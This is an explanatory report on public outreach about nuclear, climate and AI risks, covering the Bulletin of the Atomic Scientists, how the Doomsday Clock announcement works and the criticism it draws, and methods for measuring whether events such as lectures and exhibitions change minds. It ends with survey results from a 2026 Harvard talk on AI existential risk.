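# Public events and the arts in communicating nuclear, climate and AI risks

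## What this outreach is and how its effects can be measured

Organisations that warn the public about nuclear war, climate change and dangerous artificial intelligence do much of their work through press announcements, lectures, debates, film screenings, exhibitions and collaborations with artists. The harms they warn of differ in scale. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale, whether or not humanity would recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. A nuclear war between two neighbouring countries could kill tens of millions of people and still leave the world able to rebuild, in which case it would be catastrophic but not existential. Experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes of climate change would be existential.

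The best-known of these organisations came out of the atomic bomb project. In June 1945 a committee of University of Chicago scientists led by James Franck cautioned the US Secretary of War against using the bomb, but the government used it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The day after Hiroshima, according to the University of Chicago, the physicist Leo Szilard and other project scientists met to discuss how to inform the public about science and what it meant for humanity. In September they founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, which admitted only people who had worked on some aspect of the bomb, and in December the group began publishing the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The group's constitution called on members to work out their own opinions and responsibilities and "to educate the public to a full understanding"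 of the problems that nuclear energy had raised, according to the American Institute of Physics archive guide *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records, 1945-1955*.

The group lobbied as well as educated. Its first chairman, John Simpson, pushed to move nuclear technology from military to civilian oversight, and Congress did so in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Kaiser and Wilson (2015), in *American scientists as public citizens*, treat the Bulletin's seven decades of argument as a form of public citizenship. *Atoms for the people* (2012) traces the history of the Atom Train, an exhibition that Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association ran by rail in 1947–48 with help from government offices and private industry. The project also brought the scientists into conflict with a state that wanted its nuclear secrets kept. Joseph Rotblat, one of the organisers, called the train "a successful experiment",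 and the journal Nature claimed that the catalogue had sold more than 50,000 copies. Sales don't show what the buyers came to believe, though, and later outreach of this kind has had the same problem.

The Bulletin is now a science-policy organisation, which brings scientific expertise to governments and the public. Kennette Benedict became its executive director in 2005, after almost twenty years of funding security research. In an interview with Mecklin (2025), *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, Benedict recalled seeing "how all that knowledge was locked up in universities". Press events and the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin's symbol of how close humanity stands to disaster, were a way to share that knowledge more widely. In 2007 Benedict also added climate change to the risks the Clock covers, over objections from board members who thought it would dilute the message.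 The Bulletin's purpose has also expanded since the constitution of 1945, which aimed at understanding, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *About us* now says "We move people to action."

Climate groups turned to the arts partly because information campaigns had produced disappointing results. Burke, Ockwell and Whitmarsh (2018), in *Participatory arts and affective engagement with climate change*, point out that low-carbon behaviour in Britain stayed limited despite government spending on such campaigns and high public awareness. They argue that people need to care about the issue as well as understand it, and a film, play or exhibition is more likely to move them than a scientific talk. Cape Farewell, a British organisation that brings artists into work on climate change, is one of the better-known groups acting on that idea. Organisations concerned with AI came later. Max Tegmark,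 Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and the Center for AI Safety followed in 2022. Both inherited formats that nuclear and climate campaigners had been using for decades.

### Why these risks are hard to communicate

Few people alive have experienced anything like the disasters this outreach warns about, and this affects how people imagine them. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than fifty studies of how ordinary Americans thought about nuclear weapons. Interviewees asked to describe a nuclear war gave about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete content, and they talked more about ruined buildings than about hurt people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, speak almost entirely of human misery. A loss of control over advanced AI is even harder to picture because there is no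 comparable past event to draw on.

Climate change raises a different problem because people can see weather but not climate. Climate is a statistical pattern over periods often longer than a human life, as Burke and colleagues note, so people have to learn about it from second-hand figures, and many conclude that it will affect someone else, somewhere else, later. Nuclear and AI risks are also hard to see, since missiles sit in silos and submarines, and a dangerous AI system may look like a harmless one on screen.

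Efficacy, the belief that a proposed action would work and that one is able to take it, tends to be low on these subjects. For *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy*, Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner surveyed 1,133 US adults in February 2023 and asked those who did not want to get more involved what was holding them back. The most common answer, from 25%, was that they lacked the influence to make a difference. This belief is at least partly right, since one letter from one voter has very little effect on a nuclear arsenal, so outreach cannot treat it simply as a mistake to correct with better information.

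Public knowledge is also limited. When pollsters gave 1,590 US adults a list of twelve countries in June 2025 and asked which had nuclear weapons, only 43% picked the United Kingdom, according to Mahoning Matters' *Most Americans don’t know which US allies possess nuclear weapons, poll finds*. This does not seem to come from a lack of worry. In a poll of October and November 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 65% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, and 46% thought their country likely to get into one within ten years. Knowing more does not reliably make people more alarmed, either. Smeltz and colleagues found that people who called themselves familiar with US nuclear policy were more likely than others to think that the weapons made the country safer, by 56% to 43%. Familiarity was self-rated, and people who claim it may differ from others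 in many ways, so the gap does not show that learning caused the belief. But an organisation that wants both to educate the public and to persuade it to oppose nuclear weapons should not assume that these are the same goal.

People can also report high concern about an issue in a poll but rarely think about it in daily life. Fiske found that people reported fear of nuclear war when an interviewer raised the subject, but they rarely thought about it otherwise, and most did nothing about it. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, as distinct from what they think about it. Low salience seems to be a large part of the public's trouble with nuclear weapons.

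### The chain from attention to policy

An event meant to reduce a risk has to work through several steps. People must hear about it, attend, feel or learn something, perhaps change a belief, form an intention and act on it, and enough of them must act to change what a government does. Each step has its own standard of success, and each has something easier to count that can be mistaken for success.

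| Link | What would count as success | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People outside the organisation's circle notice the event and remember what it was about | Coverage that mainly existing followers read |
| Attendance | People who did not already care about the subject come | A hall full of supporters |
| Feeling and understanding | Visitors can explain the risk better than before, and it matters more to them | Applause, or a warm remark in the guest book |
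| Belief | Visitors change their view of how serious the risk is or what should happen, or rank it higher among their concerns | Agreement that they brought with them |
| Intention | More visitors plan a definite act, such as writing to a legislator | A general wish to do more |
| Action | Visitors carry out the act, and would not have done so otherwise | Acts by people who were already active |
| Policy | A government decides differently because of public pressure | A decision it would have taken anyway |

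The losses at each step multiply. If 10,000 people hear about an exhibition, 2% visit, a tenth of the visitors form a plan and a quarter of those carry it out, the exhibition has produced five acts. That may still be worth the money. A legislator or journalist among the visitors can skip several steps, and Fiske observes that the small active minority matters out of proportion to its size because it creates the events that the media cover.

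People sometimes fail to act even when they already hold the beliefs that organisers tend to focus on. When New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was about to lapse in February 2026, 91% of registered US voters wanted a new deal to keep or lower the limits, according to Axios' *Death of New START heralds "a world with more nuclear risk"* (2026). Two groups that work on nuclear issues commissioned the poll, so the figure should be treated with some caution, but Fiske reports similarly broad support in the 1980s, when 77% backed a mutual freeze on nuclear arms. Christine Wormuth, who heads one of the two groups, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, doubted that most Americans could say what New START was, so people can support a treaty's aims without knowing its name. In Fiske's review, the people who campaigned held only somewhat stronger attitudes than everyone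 else. They differed more in how often they thought about nuclear war and how firmly they believed that citizens could influence their government. A lecture that wins more agreement from people who already agree does little to change either.

### How to tell whether an event worked

An invented example can introduce most of the terms used in measuring effects. Suppose a peace group books a 100-seat hall for a talk on nuclear weapons, and 200 people ask for tickets. To find out whether the talk changes minds, the group asks people to rate the statement "The government should negotiate new limits on nuclear weapons" from 0 (disagree completely) to 10 (agree completely). The average answer is 5.5 across the town and 8.4 among the audience as they leave the hall.

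A pre/post survey puts the same questions to the same people before and after an event. A week before the talk, the people who had asked for tickets already averaged 7.8. The audience therefore moved by 0.6 points, and the other 2.3 points of the 2.9-point difference come from self-selection, the tendency of people who already care about a subject to attend events on it. An exit survey alone cannot separate these two effects, however many people fill it in.

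Researchers usually express such changes as effect sizes so they can compare studies that used different scales. The common measure, Cohen's d, is a difference divided by the spread of the answers (their standard deviation). By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the spread here is 2 points, the naive comparison with the town gives a d of 1.45, which is suspiciously large, and the pre/post change gives 0.3.

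Even 0.3 is too high an estimate of the event's effect if something else that week, such as news of a foreign missile test, contributed to the change. Measuring a comparison group of similar people who did not see the event helps separate its effect from other causes. Fiske describes how, after a heavily publicised television film about nuclear war in 1983, both viewers and people who had not watched it reported thinking more about the subject. A survey of viewers alone would have attributed the publicity's effect to the film.

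Because there are too few seats, the group can draw lots among the 200 applicants and use those who lose as the comparison group. This is random assignment. Chance alone decides who attends, so the winners and losers should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. Townspeople in general would not be a suitable comparison group, because they differed from the audience before the talk began. If the 100 losers also started at 7.8 and stood at 8.0 after the week of the missile test, the talk itself accounts for 0.4 of a point, a d of 0.2.

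With 100 people on each side, chance could produce a gap like that. The margin of error on the difference between the two final averages is about 0.55 points, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice what the group found. A study that compares only final answers needs about 400 people in each group to detect an effect of this size reliably. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer lowers that number somewhat, but few evening events draw close to that many people. Small studies that report "no effect" were therefore often too small to detect one.

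Some of the 0.4 may be politeness. If the speaker's colleagues hand out the forms at the door, people can guess which answer would please them, and a change in answers that comes from such guessing is called a demand effect. An outside pollster who does not mention the talk gets answers less affected by this guessing. Question wording can also shift answers, even when no host is present. In March 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked about enlarging the US nuclear arsenal in two ways over the same eleven days. When the question opened with a sentence about China's rapid build-up, 40% were in favour, as reported in Verasight's *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* (2026). Without that sentence, about 28% were in favour, as reported in Verasight's *Expanding the U.S. nuclear arsenal faces more opposition than support* (2026). This difference of about twelve points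 is far larger than most talks are likely to produce. An organiser who writes the questionnaire after the lecture could therefore unintentionally choose wording that makes the talk look successful.

A follow-up repeats the questions weeks or months later. In the example, the people who heard the talk average 8.0 after two months and the people who lost the draw average 7.9, so most of the effect has faded. The group also has to track who replies. If only the keenest members of the audience answer the second survey, the effect will seem to have lasted because the doubters' answers are missing.

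The group also hoped people would write letters to the town's representative. Forty of the 100 people in the audience said they would, but only nine did. This difference between what people say they will do and what they then do is called the intention-behaviour gap. Five of the people who never got in also wrote, so about five of the audience's nine letters would have been sent without the talk, and the talk produced about four.

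The lottery still doesn't show how the talk would affect the rest of the town, since most of the people who averaged 5.5 never asked for a ticket. The group could pay a random sample of residents to attend, to learn how persuasive the talk is to people who would never have come otherwise. This is useful if the group wants to put the talk on television or into schools, but less useful if it will keep attracting audiences with posters.

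These methods are even harder to apply to artworks. Burke and colleagues expect the emotional effects of artworks to be complex, long-term and hard to attribute to a particular moment. A survey at the gallery would miss an effect that appears a year later in a conversation or a vote. Random assignment is usually not feasible for studying effects on government decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty. Each decision is made once, elections, wars and budgets also influence it, and there is no otherwise identical country without the exhibition to use as a comparison.

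## The Doomsday Clock announcement as a yearly news event

The Doomsday Clock is a drawing of a clock face set a little before midnight, which stands for a human-made catastrophe. Each January the Bulletin announces whether it has moved the minute hand, and news organisations in many countries report the result. Hardly any other group that warns of large-scale risks can count on a day of worldwide coverage every year.

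### How a cover drawing became a gauge

The Clock began as a cover design in 1947, when the Bulletin was turning from a newsletter into a magazine. Its editors wanted more readers and a cover in the style of popular magazines such as Life, but they had little money, according to the Nuclear Museum. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of the bomb project's physicists, had sat in on the Bulletin's meetings and agreed to design the cover without pay. Langsdorf drew a clock to suggest that little time remained to get atomic weapons under control, according to an account by the Bulletin that TRANSCEND Media Service reposted. Langsdorf set the clock to seven minutes to midnight because of how it looked, not because of any calculation. *A history of the Doomsday Clock in 4 minutes* (English, 2024) quotes Langsdorf as saying, "It seemed the right time on the page … it suited my eye."

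For two years the hand did not move, and the drawing expressed urgency as a poster might. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, consulted colleagues and put the hand at three minutes to midnight. Readers could now compare one setting with the last, and newspapers could report a change. The accompanying text was more cautious than the picture. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* recounts that the editors did not expect bombs to fall within months or a year, but thought Americans had "reason to be deeply alarmed".

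Rabinowitch decided every move of the clock's hands until he died in 1973, when the Bulletin's board of directors took over. The Science and Security Board, made up of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, now makes the decision. It consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. For decades people called the clock the Atomic Clock. The name "Doomsday Clock" appeared in newspapers in 1968, and the Bulletin adopted it in 1972, according to National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*.

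Novelists, bands and screenwriters then gave the Clock much free publicity. It recurs throughout Alan Moore's graphic novel *Watchmen*, and in an episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary* the US secretary of state lobbies the Bulletin not to move the hand. Sinclaire (2017) lists that episode and a piece in the satirical paper The Onion among the Bulletin's successes of 2016, a year of record readership. Such publicity makes the Clock familiar, though the *Madam Secretary* episode doesn't teach viewers specific arms control proposals.

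Until 2007 the Clock's hand tracked nuclear danger. A journalist who covered the 1995 setting recalled in Science Japan's *"Doomsday Clock" reaches record-short "85 seconds to midnight"* (2026) that the Bulletin set the Clock at 14 minutes to midnight because of nuclear weapons and was not yet much alarmed by climate change. Governments held their first conference under the UN climate convention that year. The Bulletin's board later decided to count climate change too, and on 17 January 2007 the hand moved from seven minutes to five. *Doomsday clock ticks on as climate warms* (Jennings, 2007) listed global warming and oil shortages among the reasons, alongside Iran's uranium enrichment. In 2010 the Bulletin moved the hand back a minute, citing the Copenhagen climate conference as well as US-Russian arms talks.

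The 2007 change also added the life sciences and other new technologies, a category that came to include artificial intelligence. In February 2024 Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, described a "bucket of disruptive technologies" that the board watches. She thought AI could become very dangerous but said that the board "is not yet convinced that it is an existential threat", according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. The board was more worried that AI would worsen disinformation, making the other risks harder to manage.

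### The 2026 announcement, step by step

The Science and Security Board reviews the past year in private and then decides the Clock's time. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who then chaired the Board of Sponsors, said in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* in January 2018 that members explore each question, discuss it at length and converge on a number. The result is convenient for reporters because it is a single new fact that fits in a headline, and nobody outside the organisation knows it beforehand.

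Publicity began weeks before the announcement. On 5 January the newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gave the date and time, 27 January at 10 a.m. Eastern, and named the guest speaker, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. A fixed date lets editors reserve space and commission background pieces. According to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*, Popular Mechanics and The Chicago Tribune ran articles on the Clock before the announcement.

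The Bulletin also recruits other organisations to repeat the message. Every year its staff brief dozens of campaign groups in advance and supply images for them to post, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. In 2026, groups including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Future of Life Institute responded with emails, blog posts, opinion articles and letters to editors. The International Peace Bureau's *The Doomsday Clock is now set at 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) is typical. It contains a summary, a line from Ressa, a link to the full statement and a request for donations. This outreach costs the Bulletin very little, but most people on a peace group's mailing list already worry about nuclear weapons.

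On Friday 23 January, four days before the announcement, the Bulletin staged the unveiling for photographers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. The Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, and three board members, Jon Wolfsthal, Asha George and Steve Fetter, revealed a clock set at 85 seconds to midnight. The captions in Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) give the Friday date, although the story ran on Tuesday. PBS News' *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change* (2026) used a Reuters photograph from the same session. The unveiling gave photographers a way to illustrate a committee's judgment, and holding it early let picture agencies have their images ready when the news came out.

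On Tuesday 27 January the Bulletin announced the result in a written statement and a livestreamed press conference. The clock had moved from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. The change was only four seconds, but it set a record, and many news outlets reported in their headlines or opening lines that the clock was closer to midnight than ever. Examples include KSL's *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (a Reuters story) and University of Chicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

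The speakers covered topics for reporters on several beats. Daniel Holz, the astrophysicist who chairs the Science and Security Board, spoke about New START, which was due to lapse the following week. Levy (2026) reports in *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* that the atmospheric scientist Inez Fung compared the warming planet to a patient whose fever is rising while someone takes away the monitors. George described cuts to science that would weaken responses to epidemics. Ressa gave the keynote and spent much of it on technology companies, arguing that their platforms had destroyed the shared sense of fact that cooperation depends on.

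A famous guest can also draw news coverage away from the announcement's subject. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), the reporter found Ressa's words about technology companies more affecting than the threat of nuclear weapons, and wondered whether nuclear war had become "a nostalgic fear".

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) holds most of the argument. It goes through nuclear weapons, climate change, biology, AI and the spread of nationalist autocracy, which the board regards as making the other dangers harder to reverse. Then come four sets of demands:

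- The United States and Russia should resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and all nuclear states should keep to the moratorium on explosive tests and avoid destabilising missile defences.
- Governments should prevent the creation of "mirror life", synthetic cells built from mirror-image molecules that might evade natural defences, and should cooperate to reduce the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats.
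- The US Congress should reject President Trump's "war on renewable energy" and fund a rapid cut in fossil fuel use.
- The United States, Russia and China should discuss guidelines for AI in their armed forces, above all in nuclear command and control.

The board's two demands on AI address only its potential to worsen an older danger, biological or nuclear. The board criticises the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety, but it doesn't call for the order's reinstatement or propose limits on the most capable AI systems or the companies that build them. Some coverage suggested a broader message about AI. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) mentioned "unregulated AI" and mirror life in its headline, but not nuclear weapons or climate change.

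The announcement gives ordinary readers even less guidance. The statement addresses its demands to governments, and its only instruction to everyone else is "Citizens must insist they do so." At the press conference, board members advised people to agree on the facts and then take their community's concerns to local leaders, and Bell said people should demand action from national leaders or find new ones. Nobody named a bill or a vote. Many Americans who stay out of nuclear policy already think they have no influence over it, so such general advice seems unlikely to get them to act.

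### What the audience figures measure

The Bulletin reaches a large audience for an organisation that spent about $3.5 million on all its work in the 2025 financial year. Each year's Clock statement draws more than a million views, according to its 2024 report, and the whole website had almost seven million views that year. The Bulletin's most-read article of 2025, on US plans to attack an Iranian enrichment plant, had about 431,000 views, less than half as many as a Clock statement, even though there was a war over nuclear facilities that year. The organisation also credits the announcement with gains in newsletter subscribers and social media followers, and Bell told 404 Media that website traffic was up.

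These figures measure attention rather than persuasion. A view could come from a worried voter, a pupil doing homework or a hostile critic. About 46% of the website's visitors are under 35 and more than half live outside the United States, so the audience extends beyond ageing veterans of the Cold War peace movement. But visitors' age and location don't show what they thought before they arrived.

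Scholars have studied the Clock mostly as a symbol. Vuori's *A Timely Prophet?* (2010) treats its resets as attempts at "securitization", the international relations term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies urgent measures. Moving the hand back does the reverse and signals that the threat has eased. Most security claims concern a threat to a particular state, but the Clock concerns a threat to all of humanity. This makes it an unusual alarm, because humanity has no government that could respond to it. Vuori analyzes what the scientists were doing when they moved the hand, which can't establish whether readers changed their minds.

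Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Relationship between Doomsday Clock and Patterns of Mortality* describes how two of the hospital group's researchers compared the Clock's settings with US health data. When the hand stood nearer midnight, death rates from suicide, accidents, Alzheimer's disease and substance use were higher, and death rates from cancer, HIV and diabetes were lower. The researchers call the study a first step. The correlations are probably very weak evidence about the Clock's effects, because the hand has moved towards midnight for most of the past three decades and anything else with a long-term trend over those years will correlate with it.

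No published experiment seems to have tested how the Clock affects people who see it, though one would be fairly easy to run. Bell defends the symbol by asking whether a statement from scientists without it would have the same global reach. Researchers could test a related question by randomly assigning survey respondents to read the statement with the Clock, the same statement without it, or an unrelated article. A month later, they could ask all three groups how they rank nuclear war among their concerns and whether they remember any of the statement's demands.

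The indirect evidence is thin and mixed. The Clock "certainly hasn't inspired large protests or demonstrations", according to an article in Salon (2023), though some political leaders take it seriously. The Kremlin responded with alarm to the 2023 setting and blamed the United States and NATO. This response shows that the leaders of a nuclear-armed state noticed the warning, and that a government can use it against its rivals.

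### Is the number arbitrary?

Critics have asked for decades how the board translates world events into a time. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* complained that the Clock "doesn't actually measure anything", and the New Statesman (2023) asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. The Bulletin's people largely accept this criticism. Bronson, quoted in The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, called the setting a judgment among experts and "not a model spitting out a number". The Dispatch reasonably objected that the image of the Clock carries no such caveat. The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* defended the Clock as a symbol, "for lack of a better term, a vibe", and recommended that governments that want to rank dangers use formal national risk assessments.

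Krauss offered a more ambitious defence. He told The New Republic that the number is "frankly arbitrary" but its direction matters, because experts can argue sensibly about whether the world has become more or less dangerous since last year. This is reasonable for year-to-year comparisons, but in the same interview Krauss also called it significant that the hand had matched its closest point to midnight in 71 years. That comparison only works if two minutes meant the same thing in 2018 as in 1953. The Bulletin has no written scale to ensure this, and both the people making the judgment and the list of risks had changed.

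The Cuban missile crisis shows the limits of such comparisons. In October 1962 the hand stood at seven minutes to midnight, where it had been since 1960, and its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight. The dial therefore makes the most dangerous fortnight of the Cold War look much safer than an ordinary day in 2026. The Clock reflects its keepers' view of longer trends, and a crisis can begin and end between two settings. Headlines favour the claim that the world is "closest ever" to midnight, which is the claim the method supports least.

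### Does it only move one way?

The New Statesman objected that real clocks run forward, so when this one jumps back "it is hard to know what that really means". The record, at least for the first half of the Clock's life, contradicts critics who suggest that the Bulletin only ever raises the alarm. The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* counted 24 moves up to 2022, eight of them backward. Three more forward moves, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, bring the total to 27.

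| Year | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons the Bulletin gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2 to 7 | The superpowers avoided direct confrontation, and their scientists began to cooperate |
| 1963 | 7 to 12 | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1969 | 7 to 10 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1972 | 10 to 12 | First US-Soviet treaties on missiles and missile defence |
| 1988 | 3 to 6 | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles |
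| 1990 | 6 to 10 | Collapse of Soviet control over Eastern Europe |
| 1991 | 10 to 17 | START treaty, and both sides taking most of their missiles and bombers off high alert |
| 2010 | 5 to 6 | Copenhagen climate conference and US-Russian arms talks |

Through 1991, the Bulletin moved the clock's hand forward seven times and back seven times. Since then it has moved the hand forward twelve times and back once, by one minute. Readers under 35 have seen only that one backward move, so they could understandably think the clock only moves forward.

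This imbalance doesn't prove bias, since arms control did decline after the 1990s and the dangers that the Bulletin added in 2007 have mostly grown. But the table also suggests why backward moves have become rare. Five of the eight backward moves followed a treaty, which is a definite event. Good news about climate change and AI is seldom as definite, so if the board waits for an equivalent event, it may not move the clock back for a long time.

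The New Statesman also, less convincingly, likened the Clock to a danger scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99, because the hand has never been more than 17 minutes from midnight. Langsdorf drew only the last quarter of the dial, so the working range was always about fifteen minutes, and the Bulletin has used all of it. In 1991 the directors had to place the hand outside the quarter she drew.

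### Unlike risks and shrinking room

Krauss eventually turned against the Clock. According to The Spectator, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that "it's time to retire the clock" because nuclear weapons could end civilisation in a day and greenhouse gases could not. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023) argues that midnight implies a sudden and total end, whereas climate change will bring no such moment and even a nuclear war would leave many survivors who had to rebuild. The philosopher Anders Sandberg told Live Science that the symbol was easier to handle when it covered only nuclear war.

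The Bulletin replies that these dangers belong together because humans created them all and can therefore control them. It also argues that some make others worse, as when disinformation makes a nuclear crisis harder to manage. Those are good reasons for one magazine to cover them all, but weaker reasons for combining them into one number. If an arms treaty offset a bad year for the climate, the hand would stay still and readers would learn about neither. It is also impossible to tell how many of the four seconds the hand moved in 2026 were due to AI. Journalists can therefore choose which danger to emphasize. When the hand moved in 2025, left-leaning outlets such as NPR tended to stress climate change, according to AllSides' *Doomsday Clock Closer to 'Midnight' Than Ever*.

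The other difficulty is that the hand is now so close to midnight that the Bulletin has to move it in seconds. Scientific American asked whether this would soon happen when the hand stood at three minutes, and in 2020 it did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock Changed* (2020) explained the new unit as a way "to underscore the need for action". When the board moved the hand by a single second in 2025, it argued that even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger so close to midnight. Joseph Cirincione, a veteran arms control expert who is broadly sympathetic to the Clock, told 404 Media he worried that "the metric loses its power" this near to midnight, and asked what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean.

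The Doomsday Clock can no longer show how large one change in danger is compared with another. Rabinowitch moved it four minutes in 1949, sixty times the move in 2026, but no reader would suppose that the Soviet bomb was sixty times as important as everything that happened in 2025. Asked when the metaphor would break down, Bell said, "I hope we never have to find out." At four seconds a year, 85 seconds would last another 21 years, but a much worse year than 2025 would have to fit into whatever time is left.

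### Numbness and politics

The loudest complaint is now that people stop listening. "If you're always on red alert, you're never actually on red alert," the New Statesman wrote. The 404 Media reporter admitted to feeling "numb and cynical" after a decade of watching the announcements. Bell answers that more people are paying attention to the Clock than ever, and rising traffic counts against the idea that the public has become bored. It doesn't rule out numbness, because someone can click on the story every January and feel a little less each time.

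Bell also calls the Clock "a call to action", and Krauss used to say that it offered hope because the problems were solvable. But he acknowledged that people who saw it might get angry and act, or become too frightened and depressed to do anything. Which reaction is more common depends on how audiences respond to threatening messages in general, which researchers have studied separately.

Conservative critics instead accuse the Bulletin of partisanship. PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026) argued that the Clock now "signals alignment" with a political side, and The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) called the announcement a performance in the service of progressive causes. Such critics could point to the 2026 statement, which attacks Trump's energy policy by name. Cirincione had the opposite complaint.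 He expected the Bulletin to avoid the question of Trump's mental fitness for fear of seeming partisan, and it did avoid the question.

A board that thinks one government's policies are raising the risk can hardly leave them out. But naming a president probably alienates some of the readers it most needs to persuade, and a press conference gives it little chance to win them back. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) favoured a "two-way engagement model", in which scientists listen to the public's own concerns and take lay opinion seriously. Bronson similarly hoped the Clock would be an "entrance ramp" into hard subjects, with a conversation to follow. That conversation requires an in-person event where the audience can respond.

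## Lectures, debates and evenings for supporters

Organisations hold talks and discussions for different reasons, and the format usually reflects the purpose. An open lecture is mainly meant to persuade newcomers. A two-sided conversation or a debate tests the speaker's arguments against objections. An online panel reaches people who would not attend in person, and an evening for supporters brings in money and contacts. The purpose matters when organisers judge the result, because an audience that already agrees is disappointing at a lecture but normal at a fundraising dinner.

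### The dinner and the webinar

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists holds a yearly evening for supporters called Conversations Before Midnight. On 12 November 2025 the guests met at the Blackstone hotel in Chicago for a half-hour reception and a dinner. The invitation, *Conversations Before Midnight* (2025), describes them as leaders in science, policy, business and philanthropy, and offers them "high-level, exclusive conversations" with experts. Part of the attraction is famous guests, such as the film director Christopher Nolan in 2023 and the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius in 2024.

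The subject in 2025 was AI as an existential risk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, spoke alongside Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute and Collin Van Son, a winner of the Bulletin's Rieser Award. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, their predictions were both positive and negative, and the evening raised more than $235,000. That is about 8% of the nearly $2.8 million in cash and in-kind contributions the Bulletin received that year.

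Several of the sponsors were insiders, including Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, and Kennette Benedict, its former director, so the dinner probably changed few minds about whether the Bulletin's work matters. The value of the contacts made there is harder to judge. A conversation between a Google executive and a major funder of AI safety groups could matter more than persuading a hundred strangers, or it could lead to nothing, and a survey of the guests would not show which.

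The strength of the Bulletin's online events is their reach. It held about one webinar a month in 2025, and its recorded events drew more than 55,000 views on YouTube, 16 times the low 2024 total of about 3,400. Spread over a dozen webinars, that is roughly 4,600 views each, far more than most lecture halls hold, although a viewer who leaves after a minute can count as much as one who stays to the end.

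In *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs*, Webb and Hayhoe (2017) compared students at an evangelical Christian college who heard a climate lecture live with others who watched a recording. Belief in climate change rose significantly in every group, with no significant difference between the live and recorded versions. But students taking part in a study are more likely to watch a whole lecture than people browsing YouTube at home, so the result is weaker evidence of how a recording affects its usual audience.

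### The Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at an open lecture on AI. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that warns against building superhuman AI, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin teaches physics at Harvard. On 11 March 2026 the two appeared at a book event that Harvard's science division and library held with the Harvard Book Store.

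Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then talked with him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case but also raising objections collected beforehand from academics and AI safety researchers. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

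People answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. For the main question, they estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, which were under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. They also said how confident they were in that estimate, and whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. In the second survey, they also said how much they had heard about the subject before that day.

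About 180 people came. Of these, 129 filled in the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 people. To calculate averages, they treated each answer as the middle of its range, so "40–60%" counted as 50%.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already at 93%, so it could rise only slightly, to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

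The people who had heard least beforehand moved most:

| Heard about the subject before | People | Moved up | Same answer | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
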